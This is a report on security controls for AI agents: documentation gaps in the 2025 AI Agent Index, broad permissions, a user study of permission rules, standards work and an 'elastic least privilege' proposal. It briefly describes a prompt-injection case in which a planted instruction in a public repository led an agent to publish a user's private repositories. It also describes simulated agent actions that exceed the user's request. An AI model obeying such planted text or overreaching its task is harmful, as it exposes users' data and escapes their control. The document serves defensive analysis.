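*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used products, most of them closed-source. It reports public information on eight safety topics for each product, but found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing most often for business agents (66 per cent of entries) and least often for chat products (44 per cent). Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight topics.

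| Feature | Products that document it, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools' permissions and actions | 8 |
| Built-in defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |

The compilers read documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test the products, so some of the 21 products listed without a sandbox may have one that their developers didn't mention. Others may have less need for one, such as HubSpot, whose agents work mainly inside a customer's own business records. The compilers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four products sent substantive comments. The information dates from the end of 2025, and some products have probably improved since.

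An undocumented control is not much better for a buyer than a missing one, because the buyer can't know its limits or check that it is switched on.

These studies support Mallah's claim about permissions fairly well, at least for the tools that agents use. The claim about logs is probably right, but the evidence for it comes more from documentation than from tests of live systems. IBM's penetration tests of two commercial products are consistent with both claims.

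### Why broad access persists

Parkinson and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub to explain the appeal of broad access. If the user connects it with an older "classic" token that covers repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

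GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user can either create a new token each time or keep the broad one, which takes no further effort.

People also rarely refuse requests for more access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve something they shouldn't.

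Some systems don't offer narrow permissions because they were designed for people and conventional programs, for which a few broad roles were enough. Suppose an old accounting program has only two roles, one that can read invoices and one that can do everything. A company that wants its assistant to correct a single invoice has to give it the second role or build a gateway that passes on only invoice corrections. The gateway is ordinary software, but someone has to write it and maintain it as the accounting program changes.

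### The work of writing rules

Narrow permissions also require someone to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without a software background would do this. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on a model to review them. In the third group, each person set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

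The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that judged every action and 14.5 points less than the model. The confidence intervals are wide (8 to 32 points and 3 to 26 points), but neither includes zero.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted, and then they tended to say yes. The 35 people in this group faced 245 unrequested actions, of which 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the participant's approval. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time wasn't reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

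Setting four rules takes little effort, so the hard part seems to be committing to an answer before seeing the case. People also weren't more careful when they saw fewer prompts, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. An administrator who writes rules for a whole company might be more willing to choose "never", but would also have many more tools and exceptions to consider.

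### Who is responsible for which control

Several organisations usually contribute to one agent, and each can provide only some of the controls. For the office assistant, the division might look like this:

| Organisation | What it can do | What it can't easily know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injection and publish test results | Which accounts the assistant will use |
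| Agent developer | Build permission checks and logging into the harness and set safe defaults | Each customer's data, staff and spending limits |
| The company using the assistant | Issue narrow credentials, set approval rules and keep the logs | How the model works, and sometimes what the harness records |
| Cloud provider | Offer isolated machines, identity services and protected storage | Whether a valid request matches what the user wanted |

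The Index describes agents built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product of HubSpot and its business customer. HubSpot can't anticipate every use of these agents, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Platforms for building agents often supply guardrails as optional modules that customers have to turn on. Descriptions of seven of the 13 business products in the Index mentioned such options but no sandbox.

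Anthropic advises developers who use its computer-use tool to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. This advice protects a developer's customers only if the developer follows it.

A company can therefore buy an agent assuming that the developer has already restricted it, while the developer assumes that the company will. A contract could settle this by specifying who issues credentials, who keeps the logs and for how long, and who can revoke access at night. Coordination is easier when one company controls both the model and the harness, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Agent, but most developers in the Index depend on another company's model.

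### The burden on small developers

Small developers have fewer people to do this work and fewer customers to spread its cost across. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only organisation to raise this problem directly with NIST. It warned that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could lock small developers out. ACT represents those developers, but a simple calculation supports its concern. If a permission gateway and a log service cost $60,000 a year to run, a developer with 100 customers pays $600 per customer, while one with 100,000 customers pays 60 cents.

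Wallsten and Oh Lam agree that compliance costs fall harder on small firms. A developer with three employees may not be able to afford to follow the framework, even if they are right that no single firm could currently dictate it. Such a developer could rent much of what it needs from a cloud provider, but it would then depend on that provider's design.

### Where the standards stand

Final standards exist for many of the components, including OAuth 2.0 for tokens and SP 800-53 for security controls in general. The five main projects that would adapt or add to them for agents and other AI systems are unfinished as of early December 2026:

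- Control overlays: An overlay is a fully specified set of controls and guidance, adapted from a general baseline, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still only proposals.
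- Agent identity at NIST: Booth and colleagues took comments on their concept paper until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NCCoE has published a summary of the comments but still calls the project "potential".
- AI 300-1: This guide to public documentation, by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, is an initial public draft from July. It is also a "zero draft", a text meant to give standards bodies a starting point. NIST considered comments received by 16 September for the next version, which may be the final one.
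- AI 200-2: NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced this initial public draft on testing and evaluation in August and invited comments until 6 October.
- Agent identity at the IETF: Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote the July draft. An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with a version of its own, known as AIMS.

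Zhao notes that an IETF draft of this kind is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Organisations that adopt AIMS would still have to write their own access policies and decide what counts as compliance.

AI 300-1 would do little to supply the information that the Index found missing. According to Zhao, it covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, but sandboxes, permissions and logs are part of the system around the model.

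The lack of final standards is a weak excuse for waiting, at least on identity. Kasselman and colleagues propose no new protocols and mostly explain how to apply widely used standards. A company that issues short-lived tokens now probably won't have to start over when the draft is final, though it may have to change some formats. The lack of final standards matters more in purchasing, where buyers have no agreed document to cite when they ask a vendor for these controls, and vendors who provide them have no common way to prove it.

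### Slow adoption or missing technology

Slow adoption probably explains most of the gap that researchers have measured so far. No study has tried to divide it up, so this is a judgement based on which problems already have a working remedy:

| Gap | Likely main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold long-lived keys to a whole account | Slow adoption, where the system offers narrower tokens | Short-lived, scoped tokens are standard technology |
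| Local tool servers can read all of a user's files | Slow adoption | Containers can confine existing servers without changes to their code |
| Users can't read or check the agent's log | Slow adoption | Hash chains and outside checkpoints are well established |
| The log misses actions that pass through no gateway | Missing technology | Checks against a second record have had only small trials |
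| An unfamiliar task needs its own permissions | Missing technology | Software can't yet derive them reliably |

The GitHub workflows are good evidence for slow adoption, because their owners gave them too much access even though the work was predictable. Mallah is also right that no technical barrier prevents developers from showing users a tamper-evident log. But Mallah wants the log to capture the agent's full sequence of decisions, and a technical barrier does prevent that, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions.

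The two causes also overlap. People keep broad tokens partly because narrow ones interrupt their work, which would happen less if software could tell which permissions a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models both withheld access that a task required and granted access that it didn't. Even a simple rule such as "never delete" requires software to work out which tools delete things. Yan's classifier exactly matched human labels for 69 of 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous.

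Parkinson and colleagues think another piece is missing. Existing systems can grant and withdraw permissions during a task, but the model planning the task can't compare how much authority each possible step would need, or see the cost of authority it holds and isn't using. In their proposal, "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with few permissions and spends a limited budget to borrow more for a short time. Borrowing costs more as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send or change things outside. If φ is the share of the three that the agent has had so far, the cost is multiplied by

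s = 1 / (1 − φ).

Once the office assistant has read a stranger's email, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. If it then opens client files, φ rises to 2/3 and the multiplier to 3. A request to email an outsider would bring φ to 1, so the system refuses it at any price. Giving up access to the files doesn't help, because their contents are still in the model's context. The company would have to start a new session for the email, since the assistant can't start one itself.

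This would enforce the separation between reading client files and sending email without anyone having to remember it, but it would also block a job that needs all three properties. The proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, so developers would have to give it a reason.
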